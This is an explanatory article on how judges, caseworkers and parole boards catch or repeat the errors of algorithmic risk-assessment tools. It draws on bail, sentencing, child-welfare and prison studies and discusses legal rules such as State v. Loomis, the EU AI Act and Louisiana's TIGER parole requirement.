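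In one example, the tool recommended releasing a defendant on the condition of reporting to pretrial services in person. The report also described the defendant as homeless and charged with endangering the welfare of children. The officer recommended a harsher decision, noting a threat to others, signs of mental illness and an earlier release on similar charges. A judge had to decide whether any of this changed the risk enough to justify detention.

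To judge such decisions, Angelova and colleagues needed to know what would have happened if the court had followed the tool. That includes people whom the judges detained, whose behaviour on release nobody observed. They filled the gap in four steps:

1. They took all defendants at or below a given score. Some judges release nearly all of these people, so the misconduct rate among those they release is close to the rate for the whole group. (Misconduct here means missing court or a new arrest.)
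2. They drew a line through all the judges' release and misconduct rates for the group and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Because the court assigns judges to cases almost at random within a shift, the result applies to every judge's defendants.
3. They repeated this for other scores, which gave the misconduct rate the tool would produce at each release rate.
4. They compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate.

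The last step separates skill from leniency, so a judge who agrees with the tool's ranking but prefers to release more people will match the tool exactly.

About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Most judges therefore corrected too few of the tool's errors to make up for the correct recommendations they overrode. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% figure in the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*.

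Angelova and colleagues also found that 69% of judges did worse than a rule that ignores the tool and releases, at random, the same share of defendants as the judge does. In the example, that rule sets the bar of 112 cases. A judge who falls below this bar does worse than one who overrides the tool at random.

This second result is much less certain. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have done so. These figures imply that about 9% of the people they detained would have committed misconduct if released, and so that the judges detained safer people than they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were 16%, the detainees would have been about as risky as the people released, and the judges would have done about as well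 as chance.

The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is more robust. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for a range of outcomes beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The figure was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so the judges were probably not accepting more missed hearings to prevent serious crimes.

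### The minority who did better

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool, and luck alone does not explain this. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves after allowing for statistical noise.

They could not reliably identify the individual judges in the 10%, so they compared two broader groups. The weaker group contained judges with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool. The stronger group contained everyone else, some of whom may also do worse than the tool. But on average, the stronger group reduced misconduct by 1.5 percentage points relative to the tool, while the weaker group increased it by 3.5 points.

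The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at the same scores and for defendants with similar recorded facts. A court that monitored only the number of overrides could not have told the two groups apart.

Angelova and colleagues then trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the tool uses. The two models produced almost the same misconduct rates, both slightly higher than the tool's. The stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, and the weaker judges did worse. Kleinberg and colleagues had found in New York that a model of the judges outperformed the judges on average. The newer result suggests that such an average can hide a minority of judges whose departures from their usual patterns improve their decisions.

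Some of the difference lay in how judges used the rest of the report. The weaker judges were much less likely than the stronger ones to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. Judges may have given an out-of-state address so much weight because it seems an obvious reason to expect a missed hearing. The weaker judges were also more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult and people for whom the officer had noted aggravating factors, although both did predict misconduct. Angelova and colleagues do not publish figures for how well each fact predicted misconduct.

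The judges also differed in how they reacted to shocking cases. Judges' release rate for other defendants was 5.4 percentage points lower in the four shifts after they heard the case of a person arrested for homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Such crimes are rare, and the judge generally had not released the person, so the case gave little reason to think the next defendant was more dangerous.

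The release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points among the weaker judges and hardly changed among the stronger ones. Both estimates are imprecise, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The difference by race is clearer, with release rates falling by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

The stronger judges may have done better partly because of the release conditions they set. They were 13 percentage points more likely than the weaker judges to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs or alcohol. The weaker judges relied more on money bail. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate without being any better at telling who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues' method does not separate this effect from better prediction.

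A survey of 28 of the judges fits either explanation. Judges in the stronger group reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances when deciding on money bail, and less to demographic facts such as race. The factors they favored could be better indicators of risk or of which conditions would help.

A court would find it hard to tell in advance which judges will override the tool well. Experience, party, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor did not predict whether a judge was in the stronger group. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but this was the only clear result among the eight characteristics tested, and it was barely statistically significant.

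### Sentencing in Virginia

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city could legally consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges can pursue other aims, so they may override a tool even when they agree with its risk estimate.

Virginia's courts began using risk scores for non-violent felonies and sex offences in the early 2000s. A low score for a non-violent offence led to a recommendation of diversion, an alternative to jail or prison. A high score for a sex offence raised the upper end of the recommended sentence. Judges still made the final decision in both cases.

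Stevenson and Doleac compared people whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off, so they had almost the same risk but received different recommendations. Non-violent offenders who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cut-off received sentences 34% longer than those just below. The recommendations therefore influenced judges, who still diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

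The researchers then measured the overall effect by comparing changes in sentencing for these offenders with changes for offenders outside the policy. For non-violent offences, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, and total incarceration stayed the same. If the scores had helped judges choose more dangerous people to imprison, reoffending should have fallen, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. In the published article of the same title, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) likewise report no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

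Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges did not find them useful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that people who worry about growing dependence on tools would expect the opposite.

The results were disappointing partly because reoffending was hard to predict. Virginia's tool and a new one that Stevenson and Doleac built each explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although both could still sort many defendants by risk. The way judges treated young defendants also contributed.

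### Leniency towards young defendants

Young people reoffend more often than older people, so Virginia's tool, like most others, gives young defendants higher risk scores. Judges often gave them lenient sentences anyway. The table shows how defendants under 23 fared relative to older ones, both in practice and in Stevenson and Doleac's simulation of judges who always follow the tool.

| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | With judges' discretion | If judges had always followed the tool |
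|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

The judges' discretion therefore spared young defendants most of the increase that the tool would have produced.

Suppose a judge sentences a 20-year-old for theft. The tool gives him a high score, and the judge agrees that he will probably steal again. The judge may still give him probation, believing that a 20-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. If the young man reoffends, the judge's prediction was right, but a study that infers predictions from decisions would count it as wrong.

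That choice harms the victims of later crimes. People can reasonably disagree about whether it is worth that harm, and a more accurate score would not settle the matter.

Some judges may also underestimate how often young people reoffend. Sentencing records can't separate this mistake from a belief that the young deserve leniency, because both lead to the same sentence. Researchers could separate them by asking judges to record a prediction before choosing a sentence.

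Stevenson and Doleac argue that conflicts of this kind may have led earlier studies, including studies of bail, to overestimate judges' prediction errors. The evidence on bail gives this argument only limited support. Rambachan allowed for New York judges having different preferences for defendants of different ages and races, and still found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Angelova and colleagues analysed defendants in the mid-Atlantic city separately by age, and still found that most judges did worse than the tool.

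Racial disparities grew in the Virginia courts that responded most to the tool, partly because judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Culpability is a respectable reason for one kind of override, but it does not obviously justify this difference.

Virginia's judges also overrode many recommendations for diversion. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges followed all of these recommendations. Sentences became shorter and fewer people went to jail or prison, but reoffending rose slightly. This suggests that the judges' overrides prevented a little crime but increased incarceration. However, the simulation assumes that people in custody would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so it doesn't account for any good reasons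 beyond the score that judges had for jailing them.

### Blame for a bad outcome

Judges may also follow or override a recommendation because of how a mistake could affect them. Several Virginia judges whom Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

Virginia designed the sex-offence tool to allow longer sentences, but average sentences for these offenders fell after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have made judges feel safer about being lenient, since they could point to the score if the person reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender who featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. Another possible explanation is that the tool changed how dangerous judges believed these offenders to be.

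Albright found a similar pattern in bail decisions, using a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, adding the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. The judges were therefore responding to something other than new information about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that a mistake has less serious consequences for a judge who has a recommendation, because the judge shares responsibility for it with the tool.

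Elections can lead judges to override the tool less often. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so public scrutiny did not make the decisions noticeably better.

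Agreement with a tool is hard to interpret. A judge who follows a recommendation may have checked it and found it sound, or may only want protection from blame if something goes wrong.

Judges may also follow the same tool more closely for some defendants than for others. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a study by Albright (2019) of bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention widened after the state introduced a tool. Part of the increase arose because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, and the rest because judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was Black. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research in which pretrial tools reduced incarceration much less than their supporters had hoped, or not at all, and attribute this largely to differences in how far judges complied.

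### Catching wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In the bail and sentencing studies, researchers had to infer whether the tool was wrong from what defendants did later. The software fault at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline allowed a more direct test of whether workers catch the tool's errors, because De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the score workers saw with a corrected score calculated afterwards. An error here is a difference between these two scores, regardless of what later happened to the child.

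Workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate a case if its displayed score was above a threshold. They overrode the tool and did not investigate in 34% of these cases. They did so in 43% of the cases that were flagged by mistake, where the corrected score was below the threshold.

Most of those catches don't require any ability to spot errors, because workers who overrode 34% of flags at random would have caught 34% of the mistaken ones. Only the extra nine percentage points suggest that the workers recognised something wrong, and that difference is somewhat larger if mistaken flags are compared with correct flags alone.

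Workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. When the correct score called for a mandatory investigation, they investigated about the same share of cases whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

It probably helped that the fault made the tool overlook facts that workers could find in the county's records. Workers may also have been more alert to underestimates because the most serious mistake they can make is leaving a child in danger.

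The results of the investigations suggest that many of these overrides were useful. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This evidence is imperfect because it covers only the families that workers chose to investigate, and a social worker's decision to offer services doesn't prove that the child was at risk.

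The corrected scores are also an imperfect standard. Some differed from the displayed scores because the information had changed since the call. For example, the county might have later identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. A worker who had heard the caller describe that adult could seem to have detected a faulty calculation when the worker actually had newer information.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers did well partly because they could still consult the original records and had learned to assess calls before the county introduced the tool. They question whether staff trained with the tool from the start would do as well.

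### Misleading facts

If a tool misses four earlier reports of neglect, a worker who opens the family's file can notice the omission without predicting what will happen to the child.

If the tool correctly counts all four reports but a hostile neighbour invented them, the score matches the file, so comparing the two won't reveal the mistake. The worker will probably worry about the family for the same reason that the tool gives it a high score. To discover the mistake, the worker would need a reason to check who made the reports and what earlier investigators concluded.

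The same difference exists in bail cases. The reports in the mid-Atlantic city listed the facts behind each score, so a judge who knew the scoring rules could recalculate it and find an arithmetic error. Recalculating would not show that a defendant who missed a hearing had been in custody elsewhere if the report left that out, and these judges usually decided before a defence lawyer could explain.

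De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a related distinction between diagnosis and forecasting. In diagnosis, a person can in principle discover the truth at the time of the decision, whereas a forecast concerns something that hasn't happened yet. Finding a miscalculated score is closer to diagnosis. Overriding a correctly calculated risk score usually means making a different forecast, and most of the bail judges were worse at forecasting than the tool.

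## Rules and designs for human review

Laws that allow risk assessment tools usually require a human to make or supervise the final decision. They set out the human's powers in detail but rarely require evidence that the human can spot the tool's mistakes.

### Written warnings in Wisconsin

The best-known American ruling is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. COMPAS had rated Eric Loomis high risk on all three of its charts, and the judge who sentenced him took the scores into account. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The court held that judges may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing within certain limits, including that the score must not be the deciding factor (California Courts, 2024). It found that the judge had cited independent reasons for Loomis's sentence.

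The court also ordered that any presentence report containing a COMPAS score carry a written warning with five points:

- The company treats the calculation as a trade secret.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals.
- Some studies suggest that COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
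- The company designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

According to the text on FindLaw, Loomis's own report already contained cautions, including an instruction to the judge not to use the score to decide how severe the sentence should be.

All five points apply equally to every COMPAS score in the state, so they give a judge reason to trust scores less in general but don't help the judge tell a wrong score from a right one. A judge who discounts every score will repeat fewer of the tool's mistakes but also follow less of its correct advice.

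*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the warnings on 878 Americans who had served on juries. Participants judged 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed their risk estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Plainer language made no real difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate machine predictions are. The participants were not judges, and they decided on bail rather than sentences, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about Wisconsin's courts.

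The Wisconsin warning also does not mention the cut-off score. Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024), in *Code is law*, counted the errors that judges would make in a sample of 1,440 Broward defendants if they jailed everyone at or above a given score. With a cut-off of 4, they would jail 577 people who did not reoffend and release 73 who did. With a cut-off of 7, the figures would be 239 and 275. Total errors would be lowest with a cut-off of 9. The paper calls 4 medium risk and 7 high risk, each one point below where COMPAS's own bands start. Engel and colleagues argue that legislators or courts should choose between these errors openly, instead of leaving the choice inside a company's software.

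Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* but wanted more than warnings. She wrote that a judge who considers a risk score must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. An appeal court can check written reasons for a wrong fact or an irrelevant consideration, but it is much harder to check whether a judge heeded a general warning.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

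Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

The exception fits a police investigation better than a parole hearing, because it concerns involvement in a crime rather than future reoffending. Whether the Act allows a tool that predicts reoffending therefore depends mainly on the word "solely". The Act lists such tools as high-risk if they do not rely on profiling alone, but it does not specify how much else an assessment must include.

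Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice anomalies, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

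A probation officer could meet all these requirements and still make the same mistakes as the tool. The Act comes closest to requiring separate checks in its rules for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Two people must each verify a match, with some exceptions for law enforcement. The Act has no such rule for predictions of reoffending.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. They moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include predicting reoffending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

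The delay affects tools such as RisCanvi, which the Catalan prison system uses. ICREA (2024), a Catalan research institution, described it as a high-risk application that did not yet comply with the Act's safeguards. A hand-scored checklist such as the PSA might fall outside the Act, because the Act defines AI as systems that infer how to produce their output.

### Green's objection and the replies

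Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran the 2019 experiment in which people shown a tool's estimate did worse than the tool. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He concluded that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable without fixing them, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human in charge.

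Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using the tool at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan. *Predicting Recidivism Risk Meets AI Act*, which applied the proposed European rules to these tools, also concluded that lawmakers could consider requiring more proof from providers.

One reply is that human review has purposes other than catching errors. It makes a named official accountable for a decision, obliges that official to give reasons, and gives the person affected someone to appeal to. Manchanda and colleagues, who studied the magistrates in Harris County, argue that humans are needed to provide this recourse when a case has extenuating circumstances or the data are wrong, which they consider common in criminal justice.

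None of this requires humans and tools to make independent errors. If a man's file contains another man's conviction, the error will mislead both the judge and the tool. But if he can prove with fingerprints that the conviction isn't his, the judge can correct the record and have the score recalculated. The defendant supplies the evidence, so the judge only needs the time to hear it and the power to act on it.

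These replies are good reasons to give people a hearing, but they do not justify adopting a weak tool in the belief that officials will catch its mistakes, which is what Green mainly criticizes. The argument from accountability is also weaker if, as Albright suggests, judges use a recommendation to share the blame.

A correction helps only if later decision-makers respect it. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) cites reports of cases in Catalonia where prison evaluation teams lowered prisoners' high RisCanvi scores and gave reasons, but prosecutors then quoted the original scores in parole proceedings to oppose release.

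### A score that the parole board cannot override

A 2024 Louisiana law removed human review from part of the parole process. Prisoners convicted before August of that year can seek parole only if a computerised tool called TIGER rates them low risk. The law abolished parole for almost everyone convicted later. According to ProPublica, Louisiana is the only state that uses such scores to bar people from parole automatically. The score does not account for prisoners' efforts at rehabilitation, and its developers did not intend it for individual parole decisions.

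ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a ‘moderate risk.’* (2025) describes a man whose case the law no longer allows a parole board to consider, though the board could have seen how frail he was. Earlier, another man left prison after 44 years partly because the risk tool, TIGER, rated him low risk, according to LSU, the university that developed it.

The board can still refuse someone with a low score, so it can now overrule the tool in only one direction. The earlier example, in which a human and a tool are each right in 70% of 1,000 cases, shows the effect.

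| Rule | People held | Held needlessly | Released and reoffend | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the tool alone | 302 | 151 | 149 | 300 |
| Hold if either the human or the tool predicts reoffending | 449 | 249 | 100 | 349 |
| Hold only if both predict reoffending | 155 | 53 | 198 | 251 |

Louisiana's rule takes the form shown in the second row. In that row, the human prevents 49 more people from being released and reoffending but needlessly holds 98 more. A state may prefer that balance, but the review cannot help any of the 151 people whom the tool wrongly rates as dangerous.

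The law also requires parole boards to be unanimous, which adds to the caution. At one hearing in 2025, an assistant police chief vouched for Ray Soileau and four of the five board members voted to release him, but he stayed in prison because the fifth voted against it.

In the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024, the board held 1,785 hearings and released 858 people. In his first two years, it held 714 and released 185. The score requirement is only one cause of the decline. The board's director points out that reforms in 2017 had temporarily increased the number of eligible prisoners. Landry has also appointed five of the board's seven members.

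State figures also show that 22.2% of parolees reoffended within five years, compared with 40.3% of people released at the end of their sentences. Boards may have picked safer people, or supervision may have helped. The figures do not show whether boards added anything to the score, because that would require comparing people with the same score.

ProPublica reported that the board did not have to apply the requirement at hearings that granted parole for deportation.

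### Michigan's prison pilot

In a pilot starting on 1 December 2026, the Michigan Department of Corrections plans to use a new tool to assign security levels at selected men's prisons. The department developed the tool with the nonprofit Recidiviz. In an announcement reprinted in Mathews (2026), *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, it claims that the tool improves the prediction of violence by about 30%. The four security levels are I, II, IV and V. According to FOX 2's *Michigan prisons using AI to determine inmate potential for violence*, people at the lowest level have the most freedom of movement and prepare for release, while those at the highest live under close supervision.

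The department has not explained how it calculated the 30%, or whether the system will set the level or only advise staff, according to bzh.life's *У в'язницях США штучний інтелект прогнозуватиме, наскільки небезпечними можуть бути ув'язнені*, a Ukrainian summary of an American news report. The system will update its assessments as new data arrive instead of on a schedule. If a mistaken incident report can raise someone's level within hours, a review months later will come too late to prevent much of the harm.

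Evaluating the pilot will be difficult because the security level affects the outcome. A person who spends most of the day in a cell has fewer chances to assault anyone, so a wrong prediction of violence may never be discovered. The department could learn more if staff at the pilot prisons recorded their own choice of level before seeing the tool's.

### Recording a prediction and adding facts

It would also help courts if judges recorded their own predictions before seeing the tool's score. Judges could not have copied these predictions from the tool, so researchers could use them to count how often the two independently make the same mistake. Judge and tool could still share errors because they rely on the same short or faulty record, and neither could predict outcomes that depend on luck. The problem of selective labels would also remain, because courts can observe whether people reoffend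 only if they are released.

In the laboratory, lay people followed the tool about as closely whether or not they were asked for a prediction first. In the study by Portela, Castillo and colleagues, professionals made a first prediction and then revised it with the tool's help. They did not want a fully automated system, but thought a tool useful for training and for double-checking difficult cases. Recording predictions in a real court would be useful mainly for measurement, and would take up some of the few minutes a judge has for each case.

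A more direct way to deal with shared ignorance is to give the reviewer facts that the tool lacks. Of these designs, only this one could correct the score of a 40-year-old whose five arrests all date from his twenties. But extra facts help only people who weigh them well. Lin and colleagues' participants gained little from longer descriptions, and many bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have given too much weight to an out-of-state address.

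Facts that contradict a specific input are safer. A court could print the nine PSA answers beside the score and ask the defence to confirm or dispute each one. This could catch a dismissed charge or a hearing missed because the defendant was in custody elsewhere. It would not correct bias in arrest data, because an arrest that resulted from heavy patrols is still a correct entry. The faulty scores in Allegheny County suggest that staff can catch wrong inputs, but those faults were accidental and did not test such a form.

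### Reviewing only some cases

Overrides often do harm, so a court might reserve human review or machine advice for cases where it is likely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) describes a system that gives advice only when the person deciding is likely to benefit. In a large experiment, this worked better than giving advice every time. In Dane County, a similar rule that showed the judge only certain PSA reports would have cut the error rate by an estimated one percentage point, but nobody has tried it in court yet.

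This design can prevent some of the errors that people adopt from the tool. If the court lets the tool decide routine cases alone, it also prevents careless overrides, but then nobody checks those cases for wrong entries. However, Singh and Castillo note that EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects, so RisCanvi has to remain an aid to human decisions.

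It is hard to choose which cases to review. A borderline score is an obvious reason for review, but a score based on a false conviction may be very high. Rambachan and Ludwig also found that judges made their largest mistakes at the extremes of risk, so reviewing only borderline cases would miss them.

### Feedback and audits

Feedback on what happened to the people they released can help judges correct a mistaken idea of the base rate, as it helped Lin and colleagues' participants do for violent crime. But this feedback would take months or years to arrive, and it would cover only the people who were released. A judge who jails every defendant without a fixed address would never learn whether any of them would have returned to court. If the feedback consists of arrests, judges will learn to predict arrests, which reflect any bias in policing, and their mistakes may come to resemble the tool's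 more closely.

Auditing each official's overrides is meant to identify officials who replace good recommendations with bad ones. Angelova and colleagues showed that counting overrides is useless for this, and that a fair audit compares the judge with the tool at the same release rate. Even then, one judge's record is a small sample. If 30 of 100 high-risk people whom a judge released got into trouble, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 21% to 39%. An audit would need several years of decisions to distinguish most good judges from bad ones.

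An audit of overrides also misses joint errors, because officials override the tool only when they disagree with it. To find those errors, auditors would have to check a random sample of cases in which the official followed the tool. They could do this during the periodic evaluations that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. It is unclear whether officials would make better decisions if they received such audits.

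### A second model as the checker

A court could also compare the tool's scores with those of a second statistical model, which costs almost nothing to run and isn't affected by fatigue. Singh and Castillo provide the best evidence on how many of the tool's mistakes this would catch, although they set out to study how arbitrary a score is when it depends on which of several equally good models an agency chooses.

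The researchers used 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019. The outcome was a return to prison within five years for a new crime. Since people sometimes return to prison for crimes committed before their first sentence, the researchers wrote an algorithm that applies the legal rules for identifying returns for new crimes. They then searched for simple scoring formulas with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups, and collected 78.

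Two randomly picked models gave the same prediction for 91% of the people released in 2019. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of people, and they mostly disagreed about people close to the cut-off. The models gave quite different weights to the same facts, yet they largely made the same mistakes.

The error correlation follows from these figures. If the models were each about 65% accurate, like the simpler formulas from which Singh and Castillo began their search, two of them would produce these results for 1,000 people:

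| | People |
|---|---|
| Both right | 605 |
| Only the first right | 45 |
| Only the second right | 45 |
| Both wrong | 305 |

The two models' errors have a correlation of 0.80, compared with about 0.3 for COMPAS and the lay online participants. The second model's predictions would differ from the first's on only 45 of the first model's 350 mistakes, about one in eight. In the Broward County data, the participants disagreed with nearly half of COMPAS's mistakes.

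The mistakes did not have to overlap this much. Singh and Castillo derived the lowest average agreement that a set of models with a given accuracy can have, which occurs when mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across people. For 78 models that are each 65% accurate, the minimum is about 54%, roughly what independent errors would produce.

A second model can show how far a prediction depends on an arbitrary choice of formula, but not which errors come from the facts and labels both models share. If the models were wrong half the time about the 30% of people on whom they didn't all agree, those people would account for 15 of the 35 errors per 100 people. The other 20 errors would involve people all 78 models got wrong, and a reviewer would never find them by comparing models.

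When the models disagree about a person, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest of the 78 scores. Castillo (2026) announced the work in November 2026 in *In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk*. Their legal argument is that Spanish law calls for a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behaviour, which makes some doubt unavoidable, and that under a long-standing principle doubt should favour the accused. Prisoners also can't easily find out that another, equally valid model would have given them a lower score.

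| Result for people released in 2019 | One model, on average | Lowest of 78 scores |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, as a share of those who did not reoffend | 43% | 28% |
| False negatives, as a share of those who reoffended | 17% | 31% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% |

In a group of 1,881 releases, the policy would prevent about 200 false positives and add nearly 80 false negatives. The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because only 29% of the group reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would also have been right 71% of the time. The average of the accuracy rates for reoffenders and non-reoffenders rose only from 70.0% to 70.6%. Most of the effect therefore resembles that of raising the cut-off, and a single model with a higher cut-off might do about as well.

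When models disagree about a case, prison staff could review it more closely and consider facts that none of the models used. Singh and Castillo tested only the predictions and say that any new model or policy still needs a trial with the people who would use it.
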